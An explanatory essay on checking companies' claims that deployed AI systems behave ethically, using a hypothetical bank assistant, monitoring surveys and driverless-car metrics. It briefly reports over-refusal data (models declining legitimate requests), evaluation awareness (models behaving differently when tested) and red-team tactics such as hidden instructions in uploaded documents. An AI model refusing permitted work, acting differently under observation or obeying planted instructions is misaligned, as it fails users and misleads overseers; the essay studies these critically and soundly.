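# Verifying claims of ethical behaviour in deployed AI systems from operational metrics

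## What is claimed, what is counted and who checks

Companies that deploy AI systems often say that the systems behave ethically, and cite operational metrics as evidence. Verifying such a claim means working out exactly what the company means and whether metrics of that kind can support it.

An AI model is a function learned from data. An AI system is the model together with everything that makes it usable, including the databases it draws on, the filters that screen its replies, the app that customers see and the staff who run it. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) use the term "production system" only for one that processes live data and whose outputs affect users, software or an organisation's decisions. "Deployed system" means the same thing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues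 (2026) count a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation, so a pilot with a few hundred real customers qualifies. The operator is the company that runs the system, whether it built the model itself or rents it from a developer.

Tests before release cannot establish how a system will behave afterwards. Rao and colleagues point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings without the variety of real use. The same model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions. Ordinary IT monitoring is not enough either, because a system can stay online and return technically valid replies while its fairness or safety deteriorates, without triggering an error message.

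### What operators count

An operational metric is a figure computed from production traffic, meaning the real conversations or tasks that a deployed system handles, as opposed to tests.

The most important metric in claims of ethical behaviour is the violation rate, the measured share of outputs or conversations that break a stated rule. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, decides what counts as a violation. Operators seldom grade everything, so the violation rate is normally an estimate of the prevalence, the true share of violations in all traffic. The grader's mistakes also affect this estimate.

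The meaning of such a figure depends on what is counted and what the count is divided by. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This measures how often the subject comes up, not how often ChatGPT's replies violate OpenAI's written standard. OpenAI estimated that the rate of such violations fell by 65% after a model update and new safeguards. It didn't publish the rate in production traffic before or after the fall, so readers learn that the replies improved but not how often they still fall short. OpenAI also warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

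Operators also count refusals, when a system declines a request or passes it elsewhere. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers (small screening models) that divert certain requests, for instance about cybersecurity or biology, to a different model. More than 95% of sessions involved no diversion, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A refusal count alone is ambiguous, because a refusal may avert a danger or turn away a legitimate customer.

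Complaints and incidents reach the operator only if somebody notices a problem and reports it. An incident is roughly an event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, but the term has no settled definition, and Rao and colleagues note that each public incident database applies its own criteria. User ratings are the easiest metric to collect, typically through a pop-up survey at the end of a chat that asks for a score out of five.

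### A bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank has a chat assistant that handles 2 million conversations a month. The bank drew 50,000 of them at random and had them graded against its rules. The grader flagged ten, or 0.02%, none of them severe. The bank also asked users how much they trusted the assistant, and the 3% who answered gave it an average of 4.6 out of 5. Based on these figures, the bank says its assistant "behaves ethically".

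The bank's two words could mean at least four different things, although nothing here is dishonest and many operators would be glad to have such numbers.

### Four claims in one phrase

The most modest reading is a **conformity claim**, which says that the system breaks specified rules at no more than a specified rate in specified traffic. For the bank, this might be the claim that the assistant recommends a loan without giving its full cost in no more than one conversation in a thousand. The evidence is in the bank's own records, but to use it the bank needs a sound sample of conversations and a grader whose error rates are known.

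A **harm claim** is the claim that a system does little harm to users and to others. For the bank, this would mean that few customers lose money or miss a payment because of what the assistant told them. Chat records are not enough to support this claim, because the harm happens later, outside the chat. For example, a customer already in debt may read an accurate explanation of an overdraft that breaks no rules, and then borrow more than is wise. The bank would have to track what happened to people after the conversation and separate the assistant's influence from everything else in their finances. Even then, some harm is hard to find. Rao and colleagues cite AI incident researchers who ask how reporting systems could detect harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case shows it.

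An operator who makes a **robustness claim** asserts that the system would also behave well in rare, new or hostile situations. For example, the bank's assistant would still keep an account private if a fraudster tried a trick that nobody had tried on it before. Past traffic contains few or no such situations, so some of the evidence has to come from situations that testers construct. OpenAI's safety documentation for one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

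The most ambitious reading of a claim of ethical behaviour is a **competence claim**, that a system recognises what matters morally in a case and acts on it. Suppose a man with legal authority over his mother's finances asks the assistant for the quickest way to move her savings into his own account. The request looks lawful and routine. A morally competent assistant would recognise that it matters whose interests the transfer serves, and would ask about this or bring in a member of staff, even if no rule required it.

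Good outputs alone do not establish that a system is morally competent. UAB Reporter (2026) describes the philosopher Joshua May's distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities propose to test for the difference by varying the details of a case. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party. A competent system's verdict should change with that detail, but not with whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

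Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide the ability into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. They object that existing tests rely on ready-made scenarios in which the moral features are already highlighted. The moral features of the son's request to the bank are not highlighted in this way.

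Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. Conversation records can be enough to support a conformity claim. A harm claim also needs facts about people's lives, a robustness claim needs evidence of how the system behaves in situations it has not yet met in use, and a competence claim needs some evidence of why the system answered as it did. This order does not rank the claims by importance. An assistant could break a trivial rule about greetings every day without hurting anyone, and most customers probably care more about the harm claim than the others.

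### Three ways of checking

**Internal monitoring** is the operator's own measurement of its production traffic. The operator defines acceptable behaviour, records conversations, grades all or some of them, and steps in when a figure crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that this continue from deployment until the system's retirement, and that it combine automated detection with human review of serious alerts and user reports to catch what the automation misses. The advantage of internal monitoring is that only the operator sees all the traffic. In a study on its alignment blog, OpenAI took roughly 100,000 older conversations that users had shared publicly and had five recent models write new final replies. It graded these for 19 kinds of misbehaviour or safety problem and compared the results with recent production data, which it treated as the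 ground truth, reasoning that public conversations might not surface the same failures, or the same rates of failure, as private ones. No outsider could have run that comparison without OpenAI's data. The drawback is that the operator also chooses the rules and the grader, and decides which results to publish.

**Red-teaming** is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its failures. It comes from the military and cybersecurity, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that few AI specialists without such a background knew of it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. A red team at the bank might pose as a customer's spouse to extract a balance, or hide instructions to the assistant inside an uploaded document. Red teams traditionally described the weaknesses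 they found, but they increasingly report an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged to have succeeded. This resembles a violation rate, but its denominator is a set of devised attacks, so it does not directly measure how often ordinary customers encounter violations. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

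**External audit** is the examination of a system, or of the figures published about it, by a party independent of its operator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding version for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information, and would use it to verify the companies' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has fared in other industries. Publishing more does not fully solve the problem, because some details are legitimately confidential and others take an expert to interpret. For the bank, an auditor might draw a fresh sample of conversations and grade it without seeing the bank's own verdicts. Most current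 third-party assessments fall short of this proposal because they rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and how much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or the users' behaviour changes.

### The state of monitoring practice

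The broadest recent survey of internal monitoring is by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 participants convened through NIST's AI Consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the material from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring and a list of difficulties.

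| Category | What monitoring measures | Some of the gaps and barriers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable reference answers to grade against; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Little research on how each influences the other; little insight into what users intend; feedback is burdensome to collect |
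| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour by the system is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations; a complex and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, for example on human flourishing | No settled metrics for benefit to people; incident logs miss diffuse effects |

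Ethics is not one of the six categories, and the four claims map onto them unevenly. A conformity claim fits mostly under compliance and functionality. Evidence for a harm claim would come from human factors and large-scale impacts, where the survey found few metrics and little research. Security monitoring covers the part of a robustness claim that concerns attacks. None of the six categories closely matches a competence claim.

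Other difficulties affect every category. The most basic is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools; one participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Rao and colleagues also cite an AI ethics paper that describes a strong desire to monitor deployed systems against ethical requirements but limited guidance on how to do so. Companies share little information about incidents and have few incentives to share more. Thorough monitoring is expensive, particularly when people have to do the grading, and qualified staff are hard to find. Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, lists as an open question.

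The survey collected opinions. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the two smaller ones were invitation-only. The survey is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weak evidence of how well any given operator monitors its system.

A later review by Naveed and colleagues examined 94 sources on monitoring methods, 37 of them academic and the rest mainly from practitioners and vendors. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live production. For generative AI, the kind behind chat assistants, the evidence was largely non-academic material and vendors' claims. A bank that buys a monitoring product will therefore usually have to find out for itself how well it works on its own customers' conversations.

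## Stating an ethical claim so that evidence can count against it

More data cannot test the bank's statement that its assistant "behaves ethically", because nobody can say what result would prove it wrong. The bank could keep making the statement even if the violation rate doubled next month. A testable version must specify, before anyone starts counting, which results would make it false.

### From a broad concept to a score

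Social scientists have spent decades measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies their methods to generative AI, using a four-level framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The background concept is the loose set of meanings a word has. The systematized concept is one explicit definition drawn from that set, with an account of how the concept shows up in things people can observe. The measurement instrument is whatever turns the definition into numbers, such as instructions for graders, a classifier or a scoring rule. The measurements are the resulting scores.

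Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They first pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then take patterns that a reader can spot from research on language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. An output's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it. They settle all this before asking who should do the counting and what the written guidelines should contain.

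The bank's background concept is ethical behaviour, which is too broad for a single measure. The bank might narrow it to honesty about the cost of borrowing, and define a violation as a conversation in which the assistant recommends a loan without stating the interest rate, every fee and the total to repay. The instrument is then the AI grader with its instructions, and the measurement is the number of conversations it flags.

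Keeping the levels apart shows which level a disagreement is about. If a debt charity objects that the definition ignores whether the customer can afford the loan, it is objecting to the concept, and a better grader would not answer the objection. If a compliance officer finds that the grader passes replies that hide a fee behind a link, the definition may be fine and the instrument needs repair. Wallach and colleagues add that people without technical training can join the first kind of argument, but only if the definition is written down. If it exists only in a grader's code, they cannot tell what to dispute.

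AI researchers often go from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so annotators had to use their own understanding of the term, including whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. An operator who asks a grader to flag "unethical" replies without defining the term makes the same mistake.

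### The parts of a testable claim

A definition settles which behaviour the claim is about. Six more details turn it into something that a count can contradict.

| Part | The bank's entry | What the bank could do if it left this open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Recommending a loan without stating the interest rate, every fee and the total to repay | Decide case by case what was bad enough to count |
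| System version | Version 4.1, with the model, instructions and filters in use on 1 November | Credit a new version with an old version's record |
| Users and conditions | Retail customers using the bank's app, in every language it supports | Count only the easy traffic |
| Period | 1 to 30 November 2026 | Pick the best month |
| Unit counted | A conversation, counted once however many replies break the rule | Switch to whichever unit gives the lowest figure |
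| Threshold | No more than one in a thousand | Call any result low |
| Comparison | The bank's telephone advisers, graded by the same rule | Compare with whatever looks worse |

The full claim is that in November 2026, version 4.1 of the assistant recommended a loan to retail customers in the bank's app without stating its full cost in at most one in a thousand conversations, and no more often than the bank's telephone advisers did. This is a conformity claim, and either part could fail. In a sample of 50,000 conversations, more than 50 violations would put the measured rate above the threshold, before any allowance for sampling error. The second part would fail if the advisers' rate was lower than the assistant's.

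The entry for users and conditions needs particular care because it determines how widely the result applies. Wallach and colleagues note that someone who wants to know what a typical user is likely to encounter should sample typical use, while a developer looking for weaknesses to fix might sample attacks.

An organisation has to set its limit before it measures the result. If a bank measures a rate of 0.02% and then announces a limit of 0.1%, it hasn't tested its claim, because it already knew it would pass. The limit should also be based on something other than past performance, such as how many misled borrowers the bank could find and compensate.

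A comparison makes a number easier to interpret only if both sides handle similar cases. If the assistant passes complicated loan questions to the telephone advisers, the advisers get the cases in which a fee is easiest to forget, and the assistant looks better than it is.

### Whether the count captures the property

A claim can be precise but rest on a metric that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property its users say it measures. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) divide it into seven aspects and argue that it is always a matter of degree.

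Jacobs and Wallach treat reliability separately from validity. A reliable measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. They describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models used as judges, treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. If the bank runs its grader twice on the same conversations and gets different verdicts, the grader is unreliable. A grader that accepts "fees may apply" as a full statement of cost every time is reliable but not valid.

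Face validity means only that the definition and the scores look reasonable. This judgement is subjective, but it can reveal many problems with little effort. In the example of demeaning text, a colleague might quickly notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs.

Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers everything relevant to the property and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That leaves out crimes that led to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Content validity also depends on whether people agree on what the concept means, and they do not agree on what "ethical" means. It also covers how the parts of a score are combined. Wallach and colleagues imagine an audit that finds a bug keeping one language pattern out of the total, which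 makes the total wrong even though every pattern is soundly defined.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with established measures of the same property. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can be falsely reassuring, because COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also rely on arrests. The bank would learn little from checking its grader against a second AI model with the same instructions, and more from checking it against experienced compliance staff. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't accidentally track some other property. For example, a measure of demeaning text should not just pick up hostile text, although the two overlap.

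A health care case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Obermeyer and colleagues shows the harm a poor proxy can do. US health systems used models to choose patients for extra care, and many of these models predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black, although the country's health disparities would suggest the opposite pattern. Black and white patients with similar needs had had very different costs, partly because they had different access to care. The model's predictions therefore reflected access as well as need, which is a failure of discriminant validity. The model also lacked predictive validity, the ability of scores to predict related facts that did not go into them, because Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy.

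A measure has hypothesis validity if its scores agree with what is already known about the property. If researchers know that demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, but a measure of demeaning text shows no link to complaints, something is wrong with the definition or the instrument. Hypothesis validity is close to predictive validity, and some traditions merge them.

Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. An operator that suppressed every output its measure marked as demeaning might also block replies to disabled users who wanted help writing about their own lives. At the bank, managers under pressure to cut loan violations could reduce them fastest by having the assistant refuse to discuss loans at all. The violation rate would fall to zero, but customers would be worse off.

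None of these checks sets a fixed threshold for passing. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how valid a measure must be, though the standard should rise with the stakes. They also say a measure needs checking again whenever its context changes. For example, a grader that worked on English conversations about mortgages may not work on Polish conversations about overdrafts.

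### The evaluation contract and the record of driverless cars

Companies and regulators have been publishing operational metrics about driverless cars for years, so the ways of misreading them are well documented. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use that record to propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions under which operational data count as evidence for a particular claim. The evaluator starts from the claim and works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting from whatever is in the logs. The contract is meant to prevent five mismatches, in construct, exposure, domain, capture and governance. The proposal is conceptual; Lin and colleagues do not test it on any system or estimate crash rates, and they leave open how well it would transfer to other fields. The driving data are therefore better evidence that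 the mismatches occur than that the contract would prevent them.

A construct mismatch arises when people read a countable event as a measure of something broader. California has required companies testing autonomous cars to report "disengagements", when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or other concern. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, ranked companies by miles per disengagement, with Waymo at 29,944.69 and Cruise at 28,520.34. Both companies had rejected the metric a year earlier. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) quoted Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, who called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial use. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) also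 describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

A disengagement may reflect caution as easily as failure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's 2026 rules, notes that companies had to report even precautionary and routine interventions. The DMV dropped disengagements as a metric because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and now asks companies about system failures that make a test driver take over. A bank that counted every handover from its AI assistant to a member of staff as a failure would make the same mistake. Crash counts are a better measure of safety, but they don't cover everything the word means. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out that a ride can go badly wrong without the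 car hitting anything.

An exposure mismatch is a count with no proper measure of how often the event could have happened. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, makes companies report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore cautions that a company with more crashes may have driven many more miles. Carrier Management (2026) reported that when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied these crashes, it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. IIHS has since urged NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

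Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 82% figure is based on 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

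These results are strong, but only for a particular domain. The human benchmark leaves out freeways and, because crash risk varies by district, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The cities get little snow, so we can learn almost nothing from the figures about driving in it. Quoting the results as evidence about driverless cars on any road in any weather would be a domain mismatch.

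Results can differ between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) breaks this down by city, with a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own figure for Austin is 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin figures need not conflict, because IIHS counted any crash that a person would typically report to the police, and it counted only 64 driverless crashes in all four cities over about 50 million miles. Without their definitions, though, the two figures give very different impressions of Waymo's safety in Austin.

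Capture mismatches come from differences in how events get into the data. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call. Human drivers don't report many of their crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even very minor ones. In 41% of its reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 crashes in its data were of a kind that people would probably report, so comparing all 736 with police records would have been heavily biased against the automated vehicles. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported, which adds uncertainty. The bank's complaint count has the same weakness, since it would rise if the app made the complaint button easier to find.

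The governance mismatch is that an operator with an interest in the result usually controls the evidence. Lin and colleagues ask operators to disclose their definitions, data and choice of comparison so that others can repeat the work. They don't want to exclude operators, because evaluation would often be impossible without them. Waymo lets anyone download its crash lists and mileage, and the IIHS study found a difference in the same direction as the company's own study did. But Waymo still makes some of the choices. It pools the miles of successive software releases, so the headline figures do not isolate the current version. It uses the average human driver as its benchmark, and that average includes drunk and exhausted people. An alert, sober driver would be a tougher standard, but nobody has good mileage data for such drivers alone. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish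 whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides through a separate safety review before release.

### Choosing the denominator

The choice of benchmark can change a result as much as the behaviour being measured. Waymo gives an example from national statistics. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own crashed cars against its own miles, so the fair comparison is 3.3. If the benchmark were 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would seem to crash about 74% more often.

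The bank faces a similar choice. Suppose exactly one reply in each of its ten flagged conversations broke the rule on loan costs. Suppose also that conversations average eight replies, 500,000 customers use the assistant in a month, and it recommends a loan in 2% of conversations. If we accept the grader's verdicts, the same ten violations give four different rates.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
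|---|---|---|
| Message | 10 in 400,000 sampled replies | 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000 |
| Conversation | 10 in 50,000 sampled conversations | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| User | About 400 a month among 500,000 customers, if no customer is affected twice | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 |
| Risky conversation | 10 in 1,000 sampled conversations with a loan recommendation | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

The highest rate is 400 times the lowest, and every one of them is arithmetically correct.

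The rate per message is the easiest to lower artificially. If an update made the assistant split each reply into two shorter ones, the rate would halve, but customers would get no better advice. The rate can still help engineers find which replies go wrong.

A rate per conversation is closer to what a customer experiences, and the bank can sample conversations easily. But the rate also depends on what people ask about. If loan recommendations rose from 2% to 4% of conversations in January, when Christmas bills arrive, the rate would double from 0.02% to 0.04% even though the assistant treated borrowers no worse than before.

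The rate per user measures how likely a customer is to be affected, and it rises with the length of the period measured. If the same 500,000 people used the assistant all year and each violation affected a different person, about 4,800 of them, or nearly 1%, would have received an incomplete loan recommendation by the end of December. A monthly figure does not show this, which is another reason to state the period. The bank also has to link conversations to customers to calculate the rate properly, because a sample of separate conversations does not show how often the same person was affected.

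The rate per risky conversation measures how often the assistant gets it wrong when it recommends a loan, which is what a prospective borrower would want to know. It also stays at 1% in January, when the mix of questions changes. But the bank must first find the risky conversations. If its method misses loans that the assistant mentions in passing, which may be where it is most likely to skip the fees, the rate will come out too low.

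The choice of denominator determines whether the bank's claim holds. The violation rate is 0.02% over all conversations, well within the limit of one in a thousand, but 1% over conversations with a loan recommendation, which is ten times the limit. The second denominator fits the claim better because the assistant can only break the rule when it recommends a loan, so including the other 98% of conversations mostly dilutes the result. The bank could reasonably publish both figures, with a separate threshold for each, if it set the thresholds before seeing the results.

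## What a low violation rate leaves out of ethical behaviour

A bank can defend a claim that its assistant conforms to a rule if it has defined the rule, set the threshold in advance and chosen a sensible denominator for the violation rate. To claim that the assistant behaves ethically, the bank must also assume that an assistant which rarely breaks the rules has done everything it should and caused no other harm. That assumption can fail in several ways, and in some of them the violation rate falls while the assistant's behaviour gets worse.

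### Wrong rules and missing rules

An assistant that follows a bad rule still scores well. Suppose a bank requires its assistant to answer every request to close an account with a form that the account holder must sign. A widow who asks to close her late husband's account gets the form, which he can't sign, and the grader records a correct reply.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how language models treat rules that do not deserve obedience. They used an AI model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, 61 of them about creditors or insurers. In some, the authority had no right to make the rule. In others, the rule was indefensible, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Control requests concerned fair rules. The team screened out cases where a reasonable person could defend a supposedly bad rule. Across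 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of the requests to get round defective rules. They engaged with the objection in 57.5% of cases, but generally still declined to help.

The philosopher Seth Lazar compares the model families in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), which he co-wrote. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether the rule was fair or not. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating but tended to help, even with many of the harmful requests. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were better at telling the cases apart. A count of rule-breaking alone would rank the GPT models first, although they hardly distinguished fair rules from unfair ones.

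The cases were invented and given to models from early 2026 without an operator's instructions, so the percentages don't carry over to a bank's assistant. A bank may have good reason not to let its assistant decide which rules to ignore, but it can still have the assistant refer the widow to a member of staff and count that as a success.

The violation rate also misses unethical behaviour that no rule covers when graders work only from the rules. Lazar argues that as AI agents take on more kinds of work, possible situations multiply too fast for any list of rules to cover, and that a developer's list will be incomplete and ambiguous. One remedy is for experienced staff to read a random sample of conversations without consulting the rules and mark anything that troubles them. If they often mark replies that break no rule, the rules need more work before the violation rate is good evidence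 of ethical behaviour.

### Failures to help

An assistant that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero. Real models show a milder version of this trade-off. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A typical harmless request is a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

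The bank can estimate over-refusal from the sample it already has. Suppose the assistant declined or deflected the request in 5% of conversations, or 2,500 of the 50,000. Staff read 400 of these, chosen at random, and judge that the assistant should have helped in 120, or 30%. This implies about 750 wrongful refusals in the sample, or 1.5% of all conversations. Over a month of 2 million conversations, the bank would have about 30,000 wrongful refusals and 400 rule violations.

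Many of those refusals only mean that a customer has to make a phone call. Others are as serious as any violation, for example if a customer in arrears asks how to request a payment holiday, is refused because the question mentions debt, and misses the deadline. Publishing both rates together lets readers see how many wrongful refusals accompanied a low violation rate. A new filter that prevented 200 violations a month but added 20,000 wrongful refusals would probably do more harm than good, yet it would look like a success if only the violation rate were published.

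The count should include evasive replies as well as outright refusals. An assistant that answers a question about payment holidays with a link to the bank's home page has not refused, but the customer is no better off.

### Severity and who bears the harm

A violation rate gives every violation the same weight. Suppose that in one month ten sampled replies each leave out a £5 fee. In the next month, nine leave out the same fee and a tenth leaves out a £2,000 charge. The rate is 0.02% in both months, but the omitted costs rise from £50 to £2,045. Reporting each level of severity separately is safer than combining severity and frequency in one weighted score, because in a combined score a large enough drop in trivial violations would offset a disastrous one.

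A low average can also hide a much higher violation rate for one group of users. If 1,000 of the 50,000 sampled conversations were in Polish and six of the ten violations occurred in them, the overall rate would still be 0.02%. But the rate would be 0.6% for Polish speakers and about 0.008% for everyone else, a more than 70-fold difference.

Wrongful refusals need the same breakdown. Under the disparate impact rule, a common yardstick, the rate of good outcomes for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. If the assistant fully answered 90% of questions in English and 63% of those in Polish, the ratio would be 70% and the assistant would fail. The rule is a rough heuristic, and passing it doesn't prove that the assistant treats people fairly.

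### From a measure to a harm

Some harm builds up over many replies that are each acceptable. If a customer asks about an overdraft every month and is deep in debt by December, a grader who reads one conversation at a time would pass all twelve. Other harm falls on people who never use the assistant, such as a father who guaranteed his daughter's loan. He has no conversations to be graded and receives no survey, and he may not know that an assistant was involved.

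Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, offer a way to find such gaps. They borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a product of how people, technology and organisations interact. Their chain starts with a component of the system and an attribute of it that someone can observe. A measure puts a number on the attribute, and a criterion sets the limit of what is acceptable. Beyond that limit there is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. The harm itself is what people actually suffer. The bank could fill in the chain for two of its risks like this:

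| Step | Incomplete loan costs | Growing overdraft debt |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The assistant's replies | A customer's dealings with the assistant over a year |
| Attribute | Completeness of the cost information | Borrowing after advice |
| Measure | Share of conversations that recommend a loan without its full cost | Share of customers overdrawn for six months after asking about overdrafts |
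| Criterion | At most one in a thousand | No higher than among similar customers who asked a human adviser |
| Hazard | People choose loans without knowing the price | The assistant makes repeated borrowing seem routine |
| Harm | Repayments they cannot afford | Debt that leaves too little for rent or food |

The bank's violation rate measures only the hazard in the first column. To measure the harm, the bank would have to find out whether customers who were told only some of the costs later missed more payments than similar customers who were told all of them. For the second column, it would have to track customers instead of individual conversations.

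Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 papers and found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion. No paper discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or carbon emissions over time. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and very few concerned principles such as dignity and solidarity.

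Most of these papers appeared between 2017 and 2023, and the review focused on systems built for a particular application, so it is weak evidence about what companies now measure privately in their chat assistants. But it suggests that a bank looking for a ready-made measure of harm may have to build its own.

### Whether good conduct is enough

Even if the bank closed all these gaps and the results were good, it would know a lot about what the assistant does but little about why. People disagree about whether the reasons matter.

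One side holds that a deployed system only needs good observable conduct. Correct loan costs serve a borrower equally well however the assistant produced them, and its grasp of ethics doesn't help the borrower if the costs are wrong. In people, too, moral understanding does not guarantee good behaviour. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that someone can be bad at the first and still tend to do the right thing.

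Critics of this view reply that a system can give right answers without moral competence, and that the difference will eventually matter. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that judging a machine by whether its moral answers resemble a person's is open to deception, lets bad reasoning through, and may accept worse behaviour than the system is capable of. In a later experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them, and scored those by OpenAI's GPT-4 above the human ones on almost every dimension. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote persuasively about morality, but it does not show how GPT-4 would act.

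Arnold and Scheutz would replace imitation with verification. Designers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly and reasons in a way that others can inspect, so that its reasoning reliably indicates what it will do. A language model has no such list of norms to inspect, but the bank could still apply the idea to part of its system. Ordinary software could detect when a reply names one of the bank's loans and insert the full cost from the product database. An engineer could check that software line by line, which would be better evidence than a low violation rate, though only for that one rule.

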